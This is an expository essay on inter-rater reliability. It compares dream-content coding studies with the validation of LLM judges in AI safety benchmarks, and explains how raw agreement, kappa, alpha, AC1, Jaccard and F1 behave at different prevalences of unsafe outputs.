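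Both coders recorded exactly 276 characters, but they agreed on the presence of a character only 93 percent of the time. They shared 266, and each listed ten that the other had left out. The totals for misfortunes, 23 and 18, are much further apart than those for aggressions, but perfect agreement was higher, at 71 percent. Coder B seems to have found fewer misfortunes, nearly all of which coder A had also found.

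Correlations have the same weakness when they compare only the number of items. Hall and Van de Castle's totals generally correlated above 0.90, including in categories where they often disagreed about the items. Domhoff objects that such correlations inflate reliability, because they don't show how often two coders made the same decision.

Even a researcher who publishes only totals needs more than matching totals, because they may match by luck. Suppose 50 dreams contain 35 clear aggressions, ten cases of harmless grumbling and ten accidents. One coder wrongly counts the grumbling as aggression, and another wrongly counts the accidents, so both report 45 aggressions. If the next 50 dreams come from people on a skiing holiday and contain 30 accidents, with everything else unchanged, the first coder will again report 45 and the second will report 65. Both coders are making the same kinds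 of mistake as before, but those mistakes no longer add the same number to each total.

In safety tests too, a human coder and an LLM judge may each label 10 percent of a model's answers unsafe but choose different answers. If the next model makes more of the mistakes that only the judge labels unsafe, the two harm rates will differ. To find such disagreements before then, the evaluator has to compare the labels answer by answer.

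### How much does one wrong detail matter?

Perfect agreement on an aggression is hard to reach because each coder has to notice it, identify the characters involved, pick one of eight classes, and decide whether the act was initiated, reciprocated, mutual or self-directed. If two coders agreed on each decision 86 percent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on all four only 55 percent of the time.

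Hall and Van de Castle therefore also calculated agreement allowing the coders to differ on one detail. This raised agreement from 54 to 72 percent for aggressions, from 61 to 70 percent for friendly interactions, and from 64 to 71 percent for sexual interactions.

Whether the free error is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to know. If one coder puts a sarcastic refusal in A2 and the other puts it in A3, the number of physical aggressions stays the same. But if a character points a gun at the dreamer, the rules put this in A7 because the threat involves a weapon, and a careless coder might code it as an ordinary threat, A4. That is also one wrong detail, but it turns a physical aggression into a nonphysical one.

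About 18 percent of the aggressions, or roughly nine, counted as agreements under the lenient standard but not the strict one. In the worst case, all nine were disagreements about class in which the same coder always chose a physical class and the other a nonphysical one. The coders' shares of physical aggression would then differ by about 20 percentage points, more than the 16-point gap between men and women in the norms. The actual effect was probably much smaller, but it can't be calculated from the reliability table, which doesn't break the errors down by type. A safety evaluator who gives an LLM judge partial credit for choosing a neighbouring category should check whether the two categories are both safe or both unsafe.

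Dream coders normally settle such disagreements before anyone analyses the data. Domhoff's reason is that coders have blind spots. One coder may keep overlooking a category, while another confuses two. He later added that the coders should look up the rules for each disputed case and, if possible, have a more experienced coder reread the dream. This should make the final codings better than either coder's first attempt, although the 1966 figures don't measure the improvement.

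The 54 percent therefore applies to individual coders' work before anyone corrected it. It is the fairer comparison when an evaluator publishes a single LLM judge's labels without a second rater or a discussion.

### Can other coders do as well?

Hall and Van de Castle wrote the rules, so they might be expected to agree with each other better than other coders would. Schredl, in *Dream content analysis*, takes the lower figures as evidence that some ratings stay vague even with detailed rules and extensive practice, while Domhoff concludes from the same study that people who put in the time can use the system with great reliability. Domhoff's reading fits the results for objects and activities better than those for aggressions. Dream researchers have no agreed cut-off between good and poor reliability that would settle the disagreement.

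Later coders have often reported higher figures. In the studies Schredl reviews, agreement on single features of characters exceeded 90 percent. It ranged from 93 to 98 percent for classifying emotions and from 88 to 100 percent for general yes-or-no scales such as aggression and verbal interaction.

Schredl's 88 percent and the 54 percent from 1966 measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that these coders were better than Hall and Van de Castle. In Schredl's own system, a coder mostly has to decide whether a dream contains, say, physical aggression against the dreamer. Exact agreement on such a scale tends to be high for anything rare, as Schredl himself warns, and the same is true of the yes-or-no questions of the early 1960s.

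Simple categories don't always produce high agreement either. On a scale for whether the dreamer coped with a problem, Schredl's coders agreed exactly only 58 percent of the time. If a dreamer misses a train, phones a friend for a lift and arrives an hour late, two coders might both notice every event but disagree about whether the problem was solved or only half solved.

Schredl cites one systematic study of training, which he and two colleagues published in 2004 using three sets of 100 dreams. It found that training improved agreement on several scales, including aggression and verbal interaction. He also recommends that coders discuss their disagreements after training, and that researchers use those discussions to improve unreliable scales. But he thinks the person who rewrites a scale shouldn't know the dreams in the study, because the new rules may fit those dreams without improving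 agreement on others. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a judge's prompt until it matches the human labels on 200 answers runs the same risk, and needs new answers to test whether the judge has improved.

A German study gives some idea of what experience adds. Schredl and colleagues compared German dreams with the American norms in 2003, but worried that their coders were inexperienced. Domhoff, Meyer-Gomes and Schredl therefore recoded the same 383 reports for *Dreams as the expression of conceptions and concerns* (2006). Meyer-Gomes first coded them for practice. She then spent two months coding a large set of American dreams that a more experienced coder also coded, and the two resolved their differences. She then recoded the German dreams, and did so again a year later without looking at her earlier work.

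Her results were close to those of the first coders on most measures. Of 22 percentages, 17 differed by six points or less and one by seven. The other four differed more. She found a lower share of physical aggression in both men's and women's dreams, a misfortune in more of the women's dreams, and a friendly interaction in more of the men's.

Domhoff and colleagues conclude that coders can achieve high reliability with the system, and they describe Meyer-Gomes's agreement with herself as close to perfect because her last two codings didn't differ significantly. But both conclusions rest on comparisons of summary percentages, and Hall and Van de Castle's identical totals of 276 characters show how much coders can disagree even when their summary figures match. The study is good evidence that most of the published German results didn't depend on who did the coding, though the physical aggression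 result partly did. It is weaker evidence that the coders made the same decisions about the same dreams.

Training in the rules may also fail to help if the rules rely on knowledge that the coders don't share. This most likely explains the low agreement about realism in the study with a coder who had grown up in Egypt. The realism scale has four steps, from everyday events to dreams with several impossible elements. In the version Schredl prints in *Dream content analysis*, coders judge whether the events could be part of everyday life for "a person of a Western culture". None of the four steps describes that life, so coders have to rely on their own knowledge of it.

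The same study gives good reason to think that the coders were otherwise careful. Their rankings of the dreams by realism correlated at only 0.38, but their rankings by number of characters correlated at 0.94, by positive emotions at 0.71, and by negative emotions at 0.77. The average of the four, about 0.70, looks respectable but would have hidden that the coders understood realism differently.

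## How often do safety evaluations compare their LLM judge with human coders?

Nobody seems to have counted how many safety evaluations compare their LLM judge with human coders, so the claim that they seldom do is unproven. In neighbouring fields, the share of papers that check their judge ranges from 37 to about 70 percent across reviews. Many recent safety papers report a check, but they often omit the detail a reader needs to tell whether the judged harm rate is too high or too low.

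### What reviewers have counted

The largest count covers research on text generation, such as dialogue, summaries and translation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found 679 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used an LLM judge, of which 254 (37 percent) compared the judge with human ratings. The paper's headline figure is under 8 percent because its denominator also includes more than 2,600 papers that used no judge.

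Another 179 papers collected both human and LLM ratings but published no comparison. In about three quarters of them, people and the judge rated at least one of the same qualities, so a comparison was probably possible. There is little sign of improvement. In 2025, 46 percent of text-generation papers used a judge and 16 percent checked one, about a third of those that used one.

Yang and colleagues had language models read the papers, so their count also depends on an LLM coder. In a test on 90 papers, human readers agreed with the LLM coder 89 percent of the time about whether a paper contained a comparison. If the coder was wrong about 11 percent of the 433 papers with both kinds of rating, and always in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 44 percent. Most of the papers with a judge therefore probably didn't report a comparison.

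*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of work in several languages, found a much higher share, with 23 of 33 papers (70 percent) comparing the judge with human labels or other reference labels. Part of the gap probably arises because the reviewers searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "judge" and "evaluator", which favours researchers who take judging seriously enough to mention it there. They also counted a paper if it checked only one language. One team built a judge for dialogue in five languages but checked it only in English, where it probably needed checking least. Four of the 33 papers dealt with safety or toxicity, and three of those had no check. That is a bad sign, but four papers are too few to establish a rate.

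In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the judge, and 21 used one to four. Cohen's kappa was the most common agreement statistic, but only 13 studies reported it.

Content analysts who rely on human coders have also left such figures out. *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) examined 200 content analyses from communication research and found that about 69 percent included some report of reliability between coders. That is nearly twice the share in text generation. However, communication researchers already have one human coder and need only add a second to get a reliability figure, whereas researchers who use an LLM judge often have no human coder yet.

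Counting the safety papers that validate their judge would raise reliability problems too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks by having experts answer a list of questions about each paper. A second reviewer repeated the work for 46 papers, and the average kappa was only 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Whether a paper "validates" its judge is probably just as hard to code. Coders would have to decide whether it counts if a researcher looks over 20 answers informally, cites someone else's agreement figures for the same judge, or checks an older version of it.

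### Not every safety evaluation needs this check

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and take actions, in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Neither review's main results include the number of benchmarks that checked an LLM judge against human coders. Yu and colleagues found that 79 percent of benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. If an LLM judge decides what passes, its mistakes directly affect those rates.

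Li and colleagues classify 28 of the 40 agent benchmarks as scored by fixed rules and only seven as scored by an LLM judge. Software can check whether an agent sent money to an attacker's account, for example, so it would be unfair to fault a benchmark that scores this way for not checking a judge. The categories sometimes overlap. The review lists AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, as the only one scored with human rubrics, but AgentHarm also uses LLM judges to apply them.

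A researcher may also use a judge without making any claim that depends on the judge being right. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that safety rankings of small language models are unstable, and that this conclusion doesn't require human labels. That seems reasonable, but claiming that one of those models is safer than another would require some evidence that the judge's labels are correct.

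### Five checks that report kappa

Papers found by searching for agreement figures will report agreement, so they can't show how often evaluations compare their LLM judge with human coders. They probably also overstate how well LLM judges perform, because researchers whose judge performs badly can rewrite its prompt or replace it before they publish. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) is an exception, and reports a disappointing result from a small judge model tried on 54 answers. For most kinds of case, the judge matched the author's labels about as often as it would have by always giving the most common label.

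Five other papers illustrate the range of topics. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tests ten models in 12 South Asian languages. *Chain of Risk* (2026) covers unsafe content in models' reasoning as well as their final answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that look up documents before they answer, and *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity. *EUDAIMONIA* tests for undesirable social behaviour, such as flattering users or posing as a replacement for human company.

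| Paper | Items checked | Human coders | Kappa, judge and humans | Kappa, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 3,000 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 | 3 | 0.71 (reasoning), 0.74 (final answers) | No higher than with the judges |
| *SciIntBench* | 997 | 3 | 0.86 and 0.87 (two judges) | 0.88 |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | 100 | 2 | 0.90 and 0.92 (one per coder) | 0.94 |

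The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* had an unusually easy task. It received a summary of the unsafe answer that the researchers expected and decided whether the model's answer matched it. A kappa above 0.90 on this task is weak evidence of how well the same judge would handle the chatbot that refuses to break into an email account and then explains how most break-ins succeed. The judge also returned no label for 5 percent of the 6,920 answers, and the researchers counted all of these as not matching the unsafe answer. If the judge tended to return no label for the worst answers, the benchmark would understate harm even if the other labels agreed closely with the human coders' labels.

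Missing labels can also change which judge looks better. In *SciIntBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the majority of the human coders on 91.5 percent of answers and GPT-5.5 on 90.8 percent. But Claude returned a valid judgment for only 973 of the 997 answers. If its 24 missing judgments counted as errors, its score would drop to 89.3 percent, below GPT-5.5's. Both judges, like the human coders, agreed least on requests that hid their purpose, so the overall kappa probably overstates agreement on covert misuse.

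*IndicSafe* has the largest check of the five. GPT-4o labelled 60,000 answers, and bilingual coders labelled a sample of 3,000 balanced across languages, models and kinds of harm. The kappa between GPT-4o and the coders was 0.64, close to the coders' agreement with each other, although only some of the answers had more than one human coder. The kappa covers four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous), so it doesn't measure how well the judge separated unsafe answers from the rest. For example, mistaking a refusal for a safe answer lowers kappa but doesn't change the share of unsafe answers.

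Even moderate judge error could greatly affect one of the main findings in *IndicSafe*. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 percent of the time. If a model behaved identically in every language but the judge mislabelled one answer in ten at random, all 12 labels would be correct only 28 percent of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The judge probably disagreed with the coders more often than one time in ten, because a kappa of 0.64 means disagreement on roughly a quarter of the answers if the coders used the four labels in about the same proportions as the judge. A judge is likely to make similar mistakes on translations of the same prompt, which would reduce the effect, but some of the apparent inconsistency very likely comes from the judge.

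For *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with people on 86.7 percent of items, and people agreed with each other on 88.9 percent, a difference of two items out of 90. The margin of error is about seven points either way, and the sample is small for a benchmark with nine kinds of violation. If each kind had ten items, the judge could get half of the flattery items wrong and lose less than six points of overall agreement. The researchers also tried judges from two other companies, and the ranking of models barely changed. This is more reassuring about the ranking than about the violation rates, because all three judges could be too strict or too lenient.

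*Chain of Risk* concludes that its two judges are a reliable proxy for human safety judgments. This is fair for the 80 examples checked, since the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But the sample was balanced between classes, and kappa depends on how common unsafe answers are, so the figure may not hold for the answers models normally give.

### Percentages that hide the direction of errors

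Some papers report only raw agreement. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, the judge matched the human safety labels for 269 of 300 random conversations (89.7 percent). It matched the helpfulness labels for 264, and both labels for 261. So in 28 of the 31 conversations where the judge got safety wrong, it also got helpfulness wrong. Either it misread those conversations as a whole, or the two labels overlap so much that they are hardly separate tests.

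*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which tests whether web agents follow instructions that attackers have planted in the material they read, has a much larger check. People reviewed 1,584 runs, half of the main test, and in 90.7 percent of them they agreed with the judge on whether the attack succeeded. With so many runs, the margin of error is under two points. But the agreement rate doesn't show how many of the roughly 148 disagreements were successful attacks the judge missed and how many were false alarms. The true success rate could be nine points higher than the judge's if all were misses, nine points lower if all were false alarms, or the same if they were evenly split.

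*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated evaluator with human labels on 600 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and reported separate rates for the two kinds of error. The evaluator wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the responses that were not successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6 percent of those that were.

Suppose that these rates hold for two models that each receive 1,000 attacks:

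| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 400 | 10 |
| Successes the evaluator catches | 306 | 8 |
| False alarms | 14 | 23 |
| Successes the evaluator reports | 320 | About 30 |

The evaluator understates the weak model's failure rate by a fifth and triples the strong model's. Raw agreement would make the evaluator look more accurate on the strong model, because it would be over 97 percent there and 89 percent on the weak one. Readers can predict these distortions if they know both of the evaluator's error rates, but not from raw agreement alone.

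Measuring missed harms precisely takes plenty of unsafe answers, which a random sample may not supply. *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety in organisations, collected 100 safe and 100 unsafe records for each of three judges. It reported accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of flagged records that are unsafe with the share of unsafe records the judge flags. It also kept these records out of the examples the judges drew on, which addresses Schredl's worry about rules that fit only the dreams they were written for. But accuracy on a half-unsafe sample won't carry over to a benchmark where few answers are unsafe.

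Very small checks give imprecise estimates of agreement. Yu and colleagues built a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, and their judge matched an expert on 77 percent of 30 answers. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 88 percent. The disagreements are more informative than the percentage, because they arose mainly when the expert inferred something the answer didn't state. Schredl's example of a dreamer who runs from a monster without mentioning fear would present the same difficulty.

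### Did the people decide for themselves?

An agreement figure means less if the human annotators saw the judge's answer first. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint test of AI agents by several governments' AI safety institutes. Because of feedback from an earlier round, the organisers kept the judge's assessments off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. The annotators for *Who Pays the Price?* saw the runs in random order and didn't know which agent had produced them.

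*DailySafe* reports agreement after its researchers had inspected the disagreements case by case. Such a review can correct careless human labels, but if it covers only disagreements, it can only raise agreement or leave it unchanged, because it doesn't check cases where the person and the judge made the same mistake. *AI Security Leaderboard* also revisited disagreements, but relabelled them blind, which reduces the temptation to side with the judge.

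In Li and colleagues' review, three language models checked the first author's codings of 45 benchmarks and related resources and suggested no change to 99.1 percent of the entries. The researchers decline to call this reliability, because the models could see the existing codings and may simply have accepted them.

Leaving out disputed cases also makes a judge look better. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, had two people label 216 runs and compared the judge only with the 210 labels on which both agreed. Dropping six cases makes little difference, but if people disagreed about a quarter of the answers, the same procedure would drop most of the hard ones.

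*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) relies on a single annotator for 200 responses, who reported high confidence in 199 of the judgments. Without a second annotator, nobody can tell which cases are disputed. The paper notes that most harm categories have too few examples for separate estimates, and that agreement between its judge and a second automated scorer does not replace human validation.

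### What developers disclose about their graders

A developer's grader affects more decisions than most academic judges do, so its error rates matter more. The conservative grading and the leniency test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 are useful, but they don't replace measurements of how often the grader misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 percent of Fable 5.1's harmless answers and 1 percent of Opus 5's, that could produce the whole gap between their harmless response rates, even if the two models were equally safe.

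According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, people who independently assessed factual claims agreed with the company's fact-checking grader on 75 percent of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. That may be right, and it is a reason not to treat every human label as correct. The conclusion would be most convincing if the people who inspected the disagreements didn't know which verdicts were the grader's.

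Developers and academics have no common form for reporting such details. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose one in *LLJ Cards*, with 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. The questions include how the researchers built their test set, whether it contains hard cases, and whether they changed the criteria after seeing the judge's results. They also cover what harm a wrong evaluation could cause, which would help a reader decide whether a check on 80 answers is enough.

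## Which agreement statistics suit safe/unsafe labels?

The Jaccard index, F1 and, with some care, Cohen's kappa are the most useful agreement statistics for safe/unsafe labels because they depend heavily on whether the raters agree about the unsafe answers. Raw agreement and AC1, a newer alternative to kappa, can both be high for a judge that catches no harmful answers.

Evaluators can choose from many agreement statistics. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, cite a 1988 comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories. Much of the argument about these measures is over what counts as agreeing by chance.

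### A judge that agrees with people 90 percent of the time

Suppose human coders and an LLM judge label the same 1,000 outputs. The coders call 50 unsafe. The judge flags 42 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 that the coders call safe.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: unsafe | *a* = 42 | *b* = 8 | 50 |
| Coders: safe | *c* = 95 | *d* = 855 | 950 |
| Total | 137 | 863 | 1,000 |

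The judge correctly labels 42 of the 50 outputs that the coders marked unsafe, so its sensitivity is 84 percent. It correctly labels 855 of the 950 outputs that they marked safe, so its specificity is 90 percent.

Raw agreement is the share of all outputs that get the same label from both:

raw agreement = (*a* + *d*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = 897 ÷ 1,000 = 0.897

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that researchers still rely heavily on this kind of figure to validate judges. Here it hides a serious overestimate of harm. The judge flagged 13.7 percent of the outputs as unsafe, while the coders found only 5 percent unsafe, and 95 of the judge's 137 flags are false alarms. Raw agreement stays high because 855 of the 897 agreements are about safe outputs. A judge that labelled every output safe would score even higher, at 0.95.

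### Leaving out the outputs that both call safe

The simplest remedy is to ignore *d*. The Jaccard index divides the outputs that both raters flagged by the outputs that at least one of them flagged:

Jaccard = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*) = 42 ÷ 145 = 0.29

Hall and Van de Castle called this statistic perfect agreement. In Domhoff's example of the killings, *a* is 45, *b* is 2 and *c* is 3.

F1 is almost the same, except that it counts the shared flags twice:

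F1 = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 84 ÷ 187 = 0.45

F1 and Jaccard can be calculated from each other, because F1 = 2 × Jaccard ÷ (1 + Jaccard). They therefore always rank judges in the same order, but F1 is higher unless both are 0 or 1, so it makes the same agreement sound better. Hall and Van de Castle's 54 percent for aggressions, for example, would be an F1 of 0.70.

*Prompt-based zero-shot classification for analyzing delusional themes in dreams* (Hou and Yu, 2026) shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. The researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o, without further training for the task, to look for themes of grandiosity, persecution and ego ideals in 150 dream reports. Undergraduates coded the same reports, and the researchers compared both sets of codings with those of a judge who had postgraduate training and knew the coding scheme well.

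GPT-4o agreed with the expert much more than the undergraduates did when measured by the Jaccard index (0.589 versus 0.199), but their percent agreement with the expert was nearly the same (97.7 versus 97.0 percent).

If both statistics cover the same pool of yes-or-no decisions, GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on about 23 of every 1,000 decisions, and both found a theme in about 33. The undergraduates disagreed with the expert on 30, and both found a theme in only about seven. These figures are consistent only if the expert found a theme in roughly 33 to 37 of every 1,000 decisions. A coder who never found a theme would then have agreed with the expert more than 96 percent of the time, nearly as often as the undergraduates did.

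On the same assumption, the undergraduates missed most of the expert's themes, while GPT-4o found nearly all of them and added some that the expert hadn't seen. A second expert might have accepted some of those additions. The result is still encouraging for researchers who want a model to do dream coding, although about four in ten of the themes found by GPT-4o or the expert were found by only one of them.

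### Four ways to allow for chance

The other common approach keeps *d* but subtracts the agreement that would be expected by chance. Kappa, pi and AC1 all have the same form:

(raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement statistics divide the raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. They differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

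**Cohen's kappa.** Jacob Cohen's 1960 statistic rests on the idea that each rater has their own habits. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe the model of chance as one in which each rater assigns labels independently, at that rater's own observed rate. The coders used "unsafe" 5 percent of the time and the judge 13.7 percent. If they had done so without regard to the outputs, both would have said "unsafe" for 0.05 × 0.137 of the outputs and "safe" for 0.95 × 0.863. Together these make 0.8267, so

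kappa = (0.897 − 0.8267) ÷ (1 − 0.8267) = 0.41

**Scott's pi**, an earlier statistic from 1955, uses a single rate for both raters because William Scott assumed that chance labelling follows each category's true frequency. The best available estimate of that frequency is the average of the two raters' rates, here 9.35 percent. Chance agreement is then 0.0935² + 0.9065² = 0.8305, and pi is 0.39.

**Krippendorff's alpha.** Klaus Krippendorff also pools the raters' labels, but he starts from disagreement:

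alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The raters produced 2,000 labels, of which 187 were "unsafe" and 1,813 "safe". Two of these labels drawn at random without replacement would differ with probability 2 × 187 × 1,813 ÷ (2,000 × 1,999), or 0.1696. The raters disagreed on 0.103 of the outputs, so alpha is 1 − 0.103 ÷ 0.1696, or 0.39. With two raters and two possible labels, alpha differs from pi only because the draw is without replacement. This makes little difference with 1,000 outputs, but with ten, a pi of 0.39 would become an alpha of 0.42.

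Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha as the standard measure partly because it works with any number of raters and allows missing labels. These features help less when each output has one human label and one judge label. If the judge returns no label for an output, there is no pair to compare, so alpha can't show whether the judge skipped the hardest outputs.

**Gwet's AC1.** Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objects that kappa and pi treat every label as a possible guess. In the model behind AC1, raters give the right label when they know it and toss a fair coin when they don't. Two raters agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing, in which case they agree half the time.

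The difficulty is that nobody can see which labels were guesses. Gwet estimates the probability of guessing from how evenly the raters used the two labels. If *p* is their average rate of "unsafe", the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when they used both labels equally often and close to 0 when they nearly always used the same one. Half of that gives the chance agreement:

chance agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 × 0.0935 × 0.9065 = 0.17

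AC1 = (0.897 − 0.17) ÷ (1 − 0.17) = 0.88

The same 1,000 pairs of labels give a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.88. With two labels, the chance agreement in Gwet's AC1 equals 1 minus the chance agreement in Scott's pi, so as one label becomes more dominant, pi subtracts more for chance and AC1 subtracts less.

### The same judge when harm is more or less common

These figures all depend on prevalence, the share of outputs that are truly unsafe, as well as on the judge. The next table varies only the prevalence, keeping sensitivity at 84 percent and specificity at 90 percent and taking the coders' labels as the truth.

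| Share of outputs that are unsafe | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Jaccard | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Raw agreement barely changes because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of unsafe and safe outputs. It falls slightly towards the right because this judge labels unsafe outputs a little less accurately than safe ones.

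The Jaccard index and F1 rise with the share of unsafe outputs because the judge makes fewer false alarms for each correct flag. When 50 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, the judge makes 95 false alarms and 42 correct flags. When 500 are unsafe, it makes 50 false alarms and 420 correct flags.

Kappa rises from 0.41 to 0.74 between 5 and 50 percent, even though raw agreement falls from 0.897 to 0.87, because chance agreement falls much further, from 0.83 to 0.50. Two raters who label at random will often agree if both say "safe" nearly all the time, but they will agree only half the time if they use both labels equally often.

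AC1 moves in the opposite direction from kappa, and the two meet at 50 percent prevalence, where both formulas give a chance agreement of about one half. AC1 is highest at 1 percent prevalence, where only 8 percent of the judge's flags are correct.

An evaluator who tests this judge on a balanced sample could therefore report a kappa of 0.74, then use the judge on a benchmark where kappa would be 0.41 or 0.13. The judge would be just as good at recognising safe and unsafe outputs, but its flags would be much less likely to be correct.

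Kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. Critics call this a paradox, but Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. If 95 percent of items belong to one category, raters can reach high agreement and high accuracy without distinguishing between the categories. Agreement on the rare category shows that they can tell the two apart. This reasoning suits safety tests well, because the rare category is usually the one the test is meant to find. Kappa is still not a fair way to compare judges tested on different benchmarks, since the benchmarks may differ only in how many unsafe answers they contain.

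### Should dream coders use kappa?

Dream researchers disagree about kappa. Schredl, in *Dream content analysis*, recommends it for features that occur rarely and remarks that dream researchers seldom use it. Domhoff (2024) advises against it. He describes kappa as a tool for clinical diagnosis, where two raters may sometimes be guessing. He argues that trained Hall and Van de Castle coders make informed choices rather than guesses, and may only be off by one class, such as A2 instead of A3. He also objects that a single overall figure doesn't show where the disagreements came from, and that a simpler statistic is better if it is adequate.

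Domhoff's more technical objection is that no one can correct for chance without a model of how raters decide, and that the correction can badly mislead if the model is wrong. He takes this from the statistician John Uebersax. *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* (Uebersax, 1987) describes each diagnostic process by a curve showing how the probability of a positive diagnosis depends on symptom severity. The shape of the curve greatly affects kappa.

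The same thing can happen in a safety test. Suppose a judge catches 98 percent of blatant harms and 70 percent of subtle ones, such as a refusal followed by practical detail. If a model's unsafe answers are half blatant and half subtle, the judge's sensitivity is 84 percent. If nine in ten of the next model's unsafe answers are subtle, sensitivity drops to 73 percent, and kappa drops with it, although the judge hasn't changed. Two kappas may therefore not be comparable even when prevalence is the same.

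Domhoff and Schredl disagree less than they seem to, because Domhoff has codings of separate events in mind and Schredl mostly has yes-or-no scales. Domhoff sees little need to correct for chance when coders aren't forced to choose a label, and the arithmetic supports him. For the two coders with 45 killings in common, F1 is 0.947. If the reports contain 1,000 sentences, with at most one killing in each, kappa is 0.945, and with 10,000 sentences it is 0.947. Kappa approaches F1 as the number of places where neither coder saw anything grows, so Domhoff would learn almost nothing from kappa that he couldn't learn from the perfect-agreement statistic.

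Like Schredl's coders, an LLM judge has to label every item, so the outputs that both raters call safe can be counted. When most outputs are safe, a judge can agree with the other rater on most of them by calling everything safe without reading it. Domhoff's condition for ignoring chance agreement therefore doesn't hold.

His point about guessing doesn't justify using raw agreement either. A judge that labels every answer opening with an apology as safe follows a fixed rule and gives the same labels every time. It will also agree with people on most outputs if most outputs are safe. A chance correction is useful here even though nobody guessed. Hayes and Krippendorff define the zero point of a reliability scale without mentioning guessing, as the point where the labels have no statistical relationship to the items.

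Two of Domhoff's objections apply to LLM judges. A single kappa value doesn't distinguish missed harms from false alarms, and it depends on properties of the test set that are unrelated to the judge.

### Kappa or alpha?

Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa for a different reason. Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, so kappa can rise when one rater uses a label much more often than the other. For example, a judge and human coders might label 100 outputs, agreeing that 30 are unsafe and 30 are safe and disagreeing about 40. If the disagreements are evenly split, kappa and pi are both 0.20, and both harm rates are 50 percent. If the judge instead flags all 40 as unsafe and the coders call them all safe, pi stays at 0.20 but kappa rises to 0.31, even though the judge's harm rate is now 70 percent and the coders' is 30 percent.

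Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's behaviour in some circumstances. They give the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who don't often agree. When both recommend buying a share, their advice is more convincing than the same advice from two like-minded analysts, and kappa gives some credit for such agreement. But Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for the usual question of whether other coders would produce the same labels.

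That recommendation makes sense for agreement among human coders, who are supposed to be interchangeable. A judge and a coder aren't, since the evaluator uses the coder's labels to check the judge's. But a judge that flags too much is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a harm rate, so it is no advantage that kappa penalizes this less. In the table of 1,000 outputs, the choice of statistic changes the result by only 0.01. It matters more when the judge's and coders' rates are far apart, and the evaluator should report both rates in any case.

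### Does AC1 solve the problem?

Gwet designed AC1 to avoid low values when raters agree on nearly everything. In his main example, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, they disagree about seven, and they never both say no. Raw agreement is 0.944 and AC1 is 0.94, but pi is −0.03, which Gwet calls the opposite of what intuition suggests.

Which statistic is more useful depends on what the labels mean. If "yes" means safe and "no" means unsafe, the raters flagged seven outputs as unsafe between them and agreed on none. Seven cases are too few to prove that the raters can't recognise an unsafe output, but the data contain no evidence that they can. An evaluator would therefore be better off using the −0.03 than the 0.94.

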